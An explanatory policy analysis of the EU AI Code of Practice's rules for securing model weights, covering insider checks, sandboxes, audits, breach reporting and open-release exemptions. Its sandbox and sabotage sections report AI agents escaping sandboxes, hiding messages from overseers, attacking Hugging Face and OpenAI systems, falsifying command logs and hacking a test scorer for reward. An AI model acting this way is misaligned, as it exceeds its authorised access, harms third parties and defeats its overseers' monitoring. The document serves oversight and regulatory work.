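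Cases at chip companies also concern designs and know-how. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a former employee of ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing sensitive company information to a contact in Russia, in breach of sanctions. Engineers who left the American memory-chip maker Micron took trade secrets to UMC, a Taiwanese company, which pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A US judge acquitted UMC's Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua, of related charges in February 2024.

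Weights have leaked through people the developer trusted with a copy. Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, a compressed copy of an older Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. That employee did not work for Mistral or one of its contractors, so the staff checks in Appendix 4.4 would not have covered them.

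### Background checks

The first objective of Appendix 4.4 concerns people who seek work with a provider in order to attack it. The default measure is a background check on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably gain that ability. The check also covers people with such access to the systems that manage permissions, since an administrator could grant themselves access to the weights. Samwald and colleagues apply the same point of the appendix to the access given to outside experts who evaluate a model.

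A background check can expose a false degree, an invented employer or a relevant conviction. It is much less useful against someone who decides to steal after joining. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files. The Code sets no interval for repeating checks. A check also does little to stop a senior manager who can order a subordinate to copy the weights. A rule that several people must approve each copy would address this, but Appendix 4 does not include one.

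#### What the law allows

An employer that signs the Code still needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for each background check. Consent rarely works because job applicants cannot freely refuse, so employers usually rely on their legitimate interest in security. They must then show that the check is necessary and that the applicant's interests do not outweigh that security interest. Confirming the work history of an engineer who can copy the weights would probably pass this test, but reading ten years of the engineer's social media posts probably would not.

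Criminal records are harder to justify. Article 10 of the GDPR lets a private company process them only where EU or national law authorises this and provides appropriate safeguards. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity but does not mention criminal records, so it is unlikely to count as authorisation. The answer therefore depends on national law:

- In the Netherlands, the applicant requests a certificate of conduct. A government agency compares any convictions with the demands of the job, and the employer sees only the certificate.
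- In France, the applicant can supply an extract that lists only the more serious convictions. Questions to applicants must have a direct and necessary link to the job.
- In Germany, an employer may generally ask only about convictions relevant to the job, and the works council, where there is one, must agree to staff questionnaires.
- In California, most employers must make a conditional job offer before they ask about criminal history.

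The Code doesn't define "background checks" or expressly require a criminal record check, which makes it easier to comply across several countries. A provider can check identity, qualifications, work history and references everywhere, then add whatever each country allows for jobs with access to weights. If the checks allowed in one country are not enough, the Code lets the provider substitute another measure, such as giving staff there only hardened access. The provider should also keep the number of jobs with access to weights small, since a thorough check on 50 people is easier to defend as proportionate than one on 5,000.

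EU equality law prohibits a provider from rejecting everyone of a particular ethnic origin because a foreign government might put pressure on them. Doing so would also be poor security, since spies can recruit people of any background.

### Training staff to notice

The second objective is awareness, which requires Signatories to train people to recognise and report insider threats, though the Code does not say who must attend or how often. In Ding's case, prosecutors say another employee scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. A colleague trained to recognise this as a warning sign might have refused and reported it.

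Staff training does little against a thief who behaves normally, and it produces false alarms. Suppose 500 people have access to the weights, one is a thief, and colleagues report 1% of the honest staff each year. The security team will receive about five false reports and at most one true report, so it has to investigate before it acts. Staff also need to know that reporting a safety concern to the authorities does not make a colleague an insider threat. The Code's recitals preserve the protections in the EU's whistleblower directive.

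### Sandboxes and the events of July 2026

The third objective is to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration by putting "sandboxes around models". A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, writes commands, and the sandbox runs them where they should do no damage. The weights are normally stored on other machines. A sandbox mainly addresses the first of the three steps an agent would have to take to steal them: leaving the sandbox, gaining access to those machines, and sending out a very large file without anyone stopping it.

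OpenAI's sandboxing failed to contain its agents in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws in a service they used to install software packages. They used that service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

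METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Because of a mistake in the test, many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

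According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised but carried on, and a few refused to take part.

On 19 July agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems in two test runs. In one, they escaped to the underlying machine and moved on to connected systems. In the other, agents based on a different unreleased model found material left by earlier agents and used it to gain administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reported that the agents also obtained credentials for its cloud services and used them to create public entry points, which may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*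 (2026) adds that the agents targeted automated evaluation systems but did not affect the records those systems reviewed. METR did not examine this second breach.

OpenAI did not report in its August account that the agents took model weights from either company, but it did not explicitly rule this out. The agents' known motives do not suggest that they were after weights.

#### What a sandbox has to do

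OpenAI already had some form of the Code's default measure, but it did not prevent the escape. Appendix 4.4 requires only a "reduction" of the risk, so the escape does not by itself prove a breach of the Code. Still, agents can get out of a sandbox through weaknesses in the services they can reach from inside it. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk model code, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It has also restricted or replaced the shared services. A provider that wants to meet the Code's objective should probably do something similar.

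It also needs to monitor activity inside. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

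An alert helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test of the same kind. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new rules, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Appendix 4.4 does not specify who may stop a model or how quickly.

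The cleanup was also slow. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of research models and locked their weights by 23 July, then found another checkpoint from the family in use and shut it down on 29 July. A complete register of copies, which Appendix 4.2 requires, should make it faster to find such copies.

The Code makes risky tests necessary because signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities, and their evaluators may need the version with the fewest safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, restoring the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the model's tendency to attack other systems by a factor of up to 100 or more, but a test under those conditions would reveal less about what a thief could do with the model. The sandbox therefore has to be strongest when the model's other safeguards are off. In Appendix 3, Samwald and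 colleagues require "appropriate security measures" when evaluators have this kind of access.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act may not cover the internal model that was mainly responsible. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. The Code covers versions with reduced safeguards, so the sandbox objective applied to at least some of these agents.

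### Checks for sabotage

The fourth objective is to reduce the risk that someone sabotages a model's training or use. An insider might plant documents that teach a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. The default measure is to check training data for signs of tampering. If a provider records a digital fingerprint of each approved file, it can detect any later change. Statistical tools may also find unusual clusters of similar documents.

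Neither method works well against a small amount of poison present from the start. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used about 250 documents to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly rose with model size, so a larger and cleaner data set offers little protection. An insider could also alter the training program instead of the data.

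Models can distort their own training without altering any files. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI found that one agent broke into the place that held the answer to its task, copied the answer, and received a high score. Such cheating became more common during training runs that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Checking the original data for tampering would not have revealed the problem, because it came from the agent's own behaviour during the run.

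Investigators need reliable records of that behaviour. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found small falsifications in which agents had disguised the command they ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but a provider should keep at least one log that agents cannot write to.

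### Can one list serve for people and models?

Putting people and models in one definition makes sense because many of the same defences, such as narrow permissions, limits on output and a small number of copies, make theft harder for both. People and models can also work together. An employee could tell an agent to copy the weights, or an agent could write to an employee to ask for access. During the July attack, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a data set to ask for access, and others rejected the idea. Staff training that covers only suspicious colleagues would not prepare employees for such a message.

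Appendix 4.4 lists too few safeguards against models, however. Background checks and staff training apply only to people, so the only measures left for models are a sandbox and a check of training data. A human thief usually acts alone or with a few others and has reason to fear prison. A provider may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same tendencies, and in July hundreds of copies joined the same attack within days. But a provider can also test a model thousands of times before trusting it, read much of its reasoning and switch it off, which it cannot do with an employee.

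AI agents have seriously misbehaved in more than one incident. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In a version of the list that predates the July attack, none of the agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence. Detection can also be slow. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them for months.

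A better list would keep the four objectives and add three for models: monitoring of every agent that can run commands, a second barrier that does not depend on the sandbox, and a named person with the power to stop a run at once. The AI Office can ask for these without a new Code because Appendix 4 is a minimum. After July, a provider would struggle to argue that a sandbox alone is an appropriate defence for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

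## How can anyone tell whether the security works?

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the provider may not notice a theft for months. Never having detected one is therefore weak evidence that the security works. Appendix 4.5 of the Code calls for better evidence, or "assurance", that the security measures meet the Security Goal. Four of the appendix's seven objectives concern testing the defences, and the other three concern detecting and handling real attacks.

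### External reviews

The first objective is independent external validation of the security measures, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The default measure is regular reviews by an outside party. Under the Glossary, that party must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. A security firm that earns half its income from one provider would probably not count as independent of that provider.

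The condition treats an outside review as a substitute for missing skills, but a review is also valuable because it is independent. Even an excellent in-house team checks its own work with the same assumptions it used to build the defences, and its members may hesitate to tell the chief executive that a launch should wait. The signatory also decides for itself whether its expertise is adequate, which a weak team is poorly equipped to judge.

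The condition has some justification. Few outside firms know how to secure a cluster of thousands of AI chips, and the largest providers probably employ better specialists than most auditors do. Each reviewer also learns where the weak points are, which gives spies another person to recruit.

But the Code of Practice sets the opposite default for tests of what a model can do. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The arguments about scarce expertise and sensitive access apply to those tests too. A better rule for security would make external review the default and let signatories skip it if they explain why.

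Measure 8.1 provides some independence inside the company. Signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar body, that the risk measures work. In the structure the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or products.

### Simulated attacks

In red-teaming, specialists attack the company with its permission. The Code calls for "frequent" red-teaming of network and physical access "as appropriate", but does not specify the size of the team. Realistically imitating the outside attacker described in the Code would take ten people several months. A company can get much of the benefit from a smaller exercise by giving the testers an ordinary employee's account at the start, so that they spend their time testing the inner defences.

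A single successful test attack proves that there is a gap, but it takes many failed attacks to give strong evidence that the weights are secure. Suppose five independent teams try to reach the weights and all fail. If each had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Five failures therefore show, with about 95% confidence, only that the chance of success is below 45%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 10%, a provider would need 29 failures in a row. The AI Office would learn more from a list of the gaps each test found, and how long the provider took to close them, than from a statement that the provider passed.

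Bug bounties extend the search for flaws to outsiders. The Code calls for "competitive" programmes, presumably with rewards high enough to attract people who could sell a serious flaw elsewhere. The programmes cover only public-facing endpoints, such as websites and customer interfaces, so they provide little evidence about the security of the servers that store the weights.

The fourth objective, validating the defences against insiders, relies on "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the Code does not define. It could mean having a tester pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for a file. This can damage relations with staff, and the employment and data protection laws that limit background checks may limit it too. A milder test checks whether staff follow procedure. The tester poses as a senior manager, urgently asks an engineer for a copy of a checkpoint without the usual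 approval, and sees whether the engineer refuses.

The word "personnel" leaves out AI models, although the Code counts them as possible insiders. A provider could test them similarly by leaving a fake password where an agent will find it and checking whether the agent uses it.

### Noticing a real attack

A researcher who sees a company's weights for sale on a criminal forum needs a safe way to tell the company. The fifth objective covers this with secure channels for third parties. Signatories don't have to promise not to sue anyone who reports a flaw in good faith, which may discourage some reports. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, so people can bypass the company.

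The sixth objective requires detection tools "on all networks and devices" and does not qualify this with "as appropriate". Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual machines for suspicious behaviour, such as a text editor reading password files. An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors network traffic. The Code allows either or both. These tools work best against known techniques and abrupt changes, and worst against a patient thief whose activity resembles normal work.

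EDR software also creates a risk, because it needs deep access to every machine it protects. In July 2024, a faulty update from the EDR supplier CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A thief who gained control of such a supplier could reach as many computers, and Appendix 4 has no measure for checking suppliers.

Finally, a security team must monitor the alerts and respond "in a timely and effective manner". The Code sets no response time and does not require staff to be on duty at night. The team must also handle recovery, but a company cannot get stolen weights back the way it can restore a damaged server from a backup. Its plan has to settle in advance who can cut connections, which authorities to call, and what to do if someone uses the stolen copy without safeguards. Signatories could draw on new US guidance for this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block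 of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the standards institute NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices in October for handling incidents during training.

### What the AI Office sees

The AI Office learns about a signatory's security mainly from the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report explains how the signatory's security measures meet the Security Goal, justifies any substitute measures and outlines the new ones planned for the signatory's next models.

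Measure 7.4 also requires the Model Report to include any available reports from external security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract with the reviewer could keep a report from the AI Office. A signatory must justify not using an external evaluator for its model, but it need not justify not having an external security review. The Code also does not expressly require red-team results, though without them it would be hard to show that the defences meet the security goal.

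The Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it believes the signatory is acting in good faith, it may accept a delay of up to 15 business days and receive an interim report in the meantime. The interim report must give the reasons for accepting the risks, but it need not describe the security. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the Office learns how the provider protects its weights.

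Signatories may redact the Model Report only where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it. A request from an intelligence agency is not enough. Signatories may not redact to protect commercial secrets, because Article 78 of the Act already obliges the Office to keep the information confidential. The exception also covers non-European laws, so it could apply to an American provider whose data centre also holds classified US government work. The Office may be unable to check the redacted information. Companies will probably redact more as they adopt defences against states, since some of these defences use government equipment or secret intelligence.

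The public sees far less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only if and as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The published summaries give only a "high-level" description of the measures.

The Office can also send developers formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the first requests, in August 2026, were mainly about how developers stop humans or AI from stealing their models. The security questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

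### What a certificate proves

Measure 7.3 asks signatories how far their security aligns with international standards. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued alongside the Code add that the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented technical standards on cybersecurity. Most large technology companies can produce several certificates or audit reports, which prove different things:

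| Standard | What an assessment can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company has a working system for identifying and managing security risks | Whether the controls it chose would stop a given attacker |
| SOC 2 | An accountant tested the company's controls, either on one date (Type 1) or over several months (Type 2) | Whether those controls were strong enough for model weights |
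| NIST SP 800-53 | The company uses specified controls from a US government catalogue of more than 1,000 | Whether it selected the right ones, since nobody needs all of them |
| NIST SP 800-171 | The company meets US requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information | Threats peculiar to AI, such as a model that copies itself |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The company follows a European baseline for AI security, from design to disposal | Resistance to a well-funded gang, since the baseline is for AI systems of every kind |

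The scope of a certificate matters as much as the choice of standard. A company chooses which parts of its business an ISO 27001 certificate covers, so the certificate might cover its customer service platform but not the research cluster where it trains new models. The AI Office should ask for the scope statement and, for SOC 2, the full report, in which the auditor lists the controls that failed.

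Unlike the RAND levels, none of these standards measures security against a specified type of attacker. They are better evidence of compliance with the routine parts of Appendix 4, such as access management and software updates, than with its rules on weights. NIST SP 800-171 comes closest to the RAND levels, because RAND includes it in the benchmark for SL3. Outside assessors can also check US defence contractors' compliance with it, whereas SP 800-53 has no general certificate.

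A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight. The ETSI standard is not one under the AI Act, because the Commission must first request a harmonised standard and its reference must then be published in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a cybersecurity standard for the Act, but it covers high-risk AI systems, which have separate duties. No harmonised standard for Article 55 appears to exist yet. If the standards bodies take too long or produce something unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself.

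### Reporting a breach

If a company has, or reasonably suspects, a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, Measure 9.3 requires it to send the AI Office an initial report within five days. The report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any advice for the authorities. The company can send its analysis of the causes later.

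Suppose Larkfield, the invented provider from earlier sections, establishes on 6 March that intruders took a checkpoint in January. Its initial report is due by 11 March, with updates at least every four weeks after that. If it files the initial report on the last day, the first update is due by 8 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. The deadline for the initial report runs from the discovery rather than the theft, so a company with poor detection does not breach the deadline if it fails to notice a theft.

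On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Providers submit it through EU SEND, the secure platform they also use for Model Reports, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

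#### Does an ordinary theft count?

The wording of Measure 9.3 fits attacks by a model better than theft of a model. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach if the "involvement of their model" led to it, directly or indirectly. When outsiders break in and copy the weights, the model is what they steal, and its involvement did not lead to the breach in any normal sense. The required analysis of causes also fits theft poorly, because it must cover which of the model's outputs contributed to the incident.

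The Glossary nevertheless makes it fairly clear that such a theft counts. Its definition of exfiltration covers a transfer by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor", and those last words would have almost no purpose if only the model's own conduct mattered. The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by covering serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure".

In their October 2026 analysis, Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the duty covers attacks carried out by a model as well as attacks against one, though they concede that the guidelines' wording might at first suggest only the latter. On their account, the duty clearly covers theft by outsiders under the Commission's reading.

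The Act itself is less clear than the Code about whether a provider must report a theft of weights. Bastians and Herbosch explain that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and requires a result such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, and stealing weights damages none. The Commission's broader reading does not bind the courts. A signatory that hides a theft would clearly break its promise under the Code, but a provider that has not signed the Code could argue in court that it had no duty to report.

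Providers may already be reading the reporting duty narrowly. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report. Bastians and Herbosch think legal uncertainty may partly explain the omission.

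A clearer rule would specify the event to be reported and drop the test of involvement. The Institute for Law & AI, whose website carries the article by Bastians and Herbosch, proposes such a rule for California, where current law makes theft of frontier model weights reportable only if it causes death or injury. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. This makes sense because a developer can often tell that its weights have been stolen but can't see what the thief does with them.

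#### Overlap with other EU laws

Two other EU laws may require a separate report of the same theft. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors. These include cloud computing and data centres but not AI model development, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft fall under it through their cloud businesses. A company that only sells access to its model over the internet might also count as a cloud provider, though this is debatable. For cloud companies, the Commission's rules treat an incident as significant if it could expose the company's trade secrets, which would normally include its weights. NIS2 also requires companies to manage risks from suppliers.

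The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU. A model that runs only on its provider's servers is not such a product, but the law covers chatbot apps and the remote processing they need to work. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin in December 2027. A provider may have to report a break-in at the servers behind its app if the break-in threatens the product's security, though it is less certain that it would have to report theft of the weights alone.

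| Rules | First report | Follow-up | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Measure 9.3 | 5 days | At least every four weeks | 60 days after resolution |
| NIS2 | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |
| Cyber Resilience Act (severe incidents) | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |

The reports under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act go to cybersecurity authorities, not the AI Office, so a national authority could learn of a theft four days before the Office does.

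### Secrecy and independent audits

Providers have good reason to keep details of their security secret. A network map, a list of people who can copy the weights, or a red-team finding that hasn't been fixed would save an attacker months of work. Even a confidential report creates another copy of that information, and the AI Office's collection of Model Reports must be an attractive target.

But a company can use the same reasons to hide weak security, and much of what outsiders need to know would hardly help a thief. A provider could publish which attackers its security goal covers, who last reviewed its defences, which sites the review included and whether serious problems remain open. The last is the most sensitive, so the provider could publish it after a delay.

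Independent auditors could see the details on the public's behalf. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of whole companies that cover four areas of risk, including information security and, within it, model theft. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry practice. The most sensitive material could stay on site, where only part of the audit team would see it under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted version.

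The proposal includes four assurance levels, which describe how much an audit can prove. They range from AAL-1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to AAL-4, where auditors could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, for frontier developers in general. For the most advanced developers, they recommend moving soon to AAL-2, which involves deeper access and less reliance on the company's word. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so for now a company could conceal a serious weakness even from a good audit.

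Audits also have familiar problems. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and auditors can work through a checklist instead of examining the security closely. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which matters for weights because a single new cluster can make last month's review obsolete.

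The EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, nor does it require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends both, with independent investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A foiled theft would be a useful near miss to investigate, because other providers may have the same weakness and the thieves may try them next.

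The AI Office could start by using its existing powers to ask a signatory why it considers its internal expertise adequate and to request the latest red-team findings. Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access through interfaces or source code. However, the Act gives the Office no express right to inspect a provider's data centre, so to check locks, guards and forgotten servers, it depends on the provider's account or on an auditor the provider agrees to let in.

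## What happens when a model is released openly or fine-tuned by others?

Commitment 6 requires a signatory to protect a model's weights only until they are available for public download or the signatory securely deletes them. It does not require any protection for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

Both rules rest on the idea that security matters only if a theft would add to the existing danger. Nobody needs to steal a public file, and a gang that can download a better model for free has little reason to spend EUR 1 million stealing a worse one. This reasoning is sensible, but the exemption depends on a comparison between models, and the Code gives very little guidance on how to make it.

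### Comparing a model with the best free one

The Code exempts a model only if it is inferior to a downloadable one, so a model that equals the best downloadable one still needs protection. The Code does not specify which capabilities to compare. Suppose Larkfield, the invented provider from earlier sections, has a model that breaks into 9 of its 40 test networks. The best downloadable model breaks into only 6 but is better at mathematics, law and translation. On an average score, Larkfield's model is inferior and Larkfield could stop protecting it, even though a gang that wants to break into networks would still have good reason to steal it.

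The best reading is probably that a model must be inferior in every capability that matters for systemic risk, such as hacking, helping to make weapons and operating autonomously. This fits the purpose of Commitment 6, which is to limit systemic risk from theft. Requiring a model to be inferior at everything would make the exemption almost useless, because a model that was slightly better at a harmless task, such as writing Estonian poetry, would not qualify.

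The wording also requires a single downloadable model to be superior. A provider could not point to one open model that is superior in hacking and another that is superior in biology, even though a thief could download both.

The cost of running a model also matters to a thief, but the Code doesn't account for it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes one leading open model as "3T-class", or roughly 3 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes and need about 19 H100 chips. Some thieves would therefore prefer a slightly weaker closed model that runs on a single machine.

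The Code's wording also creates a technical problem. "Model" in the Code normally means a systemic-risk model, so on a literal reading a downloadable model counts only if it belongs to that class. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that several well-known open models used less than 10^25 FLOP in training, including Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24). They could still be in the class because of their capabilities. But the literal reading makes little sense, because a free model's classification under EU law does not change how useful it is to a would-be thief as an alternative to stealing one.

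#### Who makes the comparison?

The signatory decides whether its model is exempt, and Commitment 6 does not require a particular test, a safety margin or notice to the AI Office. The Code is much more careful in Appendix 2, which lets signatories skip some evaluations if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For each systemic risk, the new model must not score materially higher on any relevant benchmark, and the signatory must foresee no materially different way for harm to occur. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A signatory that wants its exemption under Commitment 6 to survive a challenge could use the same test.

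The exemption appears only in the Code, not in Article 55 of the Act, so a provider that has not signed the Code would have to persuade the AI Office that little or no security is "adequate" for an outdated model.

#### One version at a time

Under the Glossary, comparisons for Commitment 6 are made between individual versions of models, so a provider can stop protecting a small version while still protecting the large one. A provider should not get an exemption merely because a version refuses to answer. A version that refuses to write malware may score below an open model on a hacking test, but a thief can remove the refusals. A fair comparison therefore measures what each version can do without them.

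Versions that other people have modified count as downloadable models in the comparison. If a hobbyist posts a fine-tuned open model that is unusually good at chemistry, more closed models may become exempt that day.

### Which models are exempt in late 2026?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Kimi scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of ability, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The first closed model to reach Kimi's score was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

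If models are compared by overall score, every closed model released before September is now exempt from the protection requirement, including Claude Fable 5, from June. Fable 5.1 is level with Kimi, so it still needs protection, as does Fable 5.2. The threshold rose when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and the next strong open release will raise it again.

The answer is different for hacking ability. The leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier, in March or April 2026. Claude Fable 5 is therefore probably still better at hacking than any model a criminal can download, so on the risk-based reading Anthropic has to keep protecting it. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not change this, because Moonshot cut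 hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Other estimates also vary with the ability measured. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute study of AI models' hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

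| Ability | Source | Date | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General, average since January | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | Semafor | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

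A provider that chose its own measure could therefore lengthen or shorten its protection duties by several months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for models of different ages, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The figures also cover only publicly available models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and their strongest internal models will stay above the line for longer.

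The exemption applies to publicly available weights whatever their licence. The European Commission does not regard a model as open source if its licence bans commercial use, but anyone can still download the weights, and a criminal will ignore the licence. Weights that a developer sends only to approved applicants are not publicly available, so the exemption does not cover them.

### Preparing an open release

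A provider that plans to publish its weights must protect them fully until they are online, even if it has already announced the date. It must also establish that the risks of publishing are acceptable, which is harder than for a closed model because the provider cannot recall the weights once others have copied them. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", and Appendix 3 requires the signatory to test them against such attacks.

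One of the Code's examples of a safeguard is to sell access to the model at first and hold back the weights. Moonshot, which has not signed the Code, did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model in October and put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The gap of about two weeks was too short to learn much about misuse.

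The AI Office should probably not let a signatory deliver its Model Report late for an open release, because the Office can do little about a problem it finds once the weights are online. If a provider that already sells access to a model decides to publish the weights, Measure 7.6 probably requires a new risk assessment and an updated report before publication, because publication changes what people can do with the model.

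The provider's arguments also have to be consistent. If it has told the Office that theft by a ten-person gang would be unacceptable, it would have to show what has changed before publishing the model's weights six months later. Freely available models might have caught up, or the provider might have removed dangerous knowledge from the public version. In the second case, the original version is still secret and needs protection.

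### Leaks before release

A leak shortly before a planned release could still do harm, because the leaked copy could be a version without safety training, or one the provider would have decided not to publish after further tests. A leak also shortens the time defenders have to prepare. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A provider might want to give browser makers a few weeks with a new model before criminals get it, and a leak would remove that head start.

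The LLaMA leak of 2023 shows how little a developer can do once its model's weights have leaked. Within days, hobbyists without Meta's approval were running the smaller versions on laptops. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for research and commercial use.

The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 carried a watermark, according to the company's chief executive. A watermark can help trace a leak but does not prevent one.

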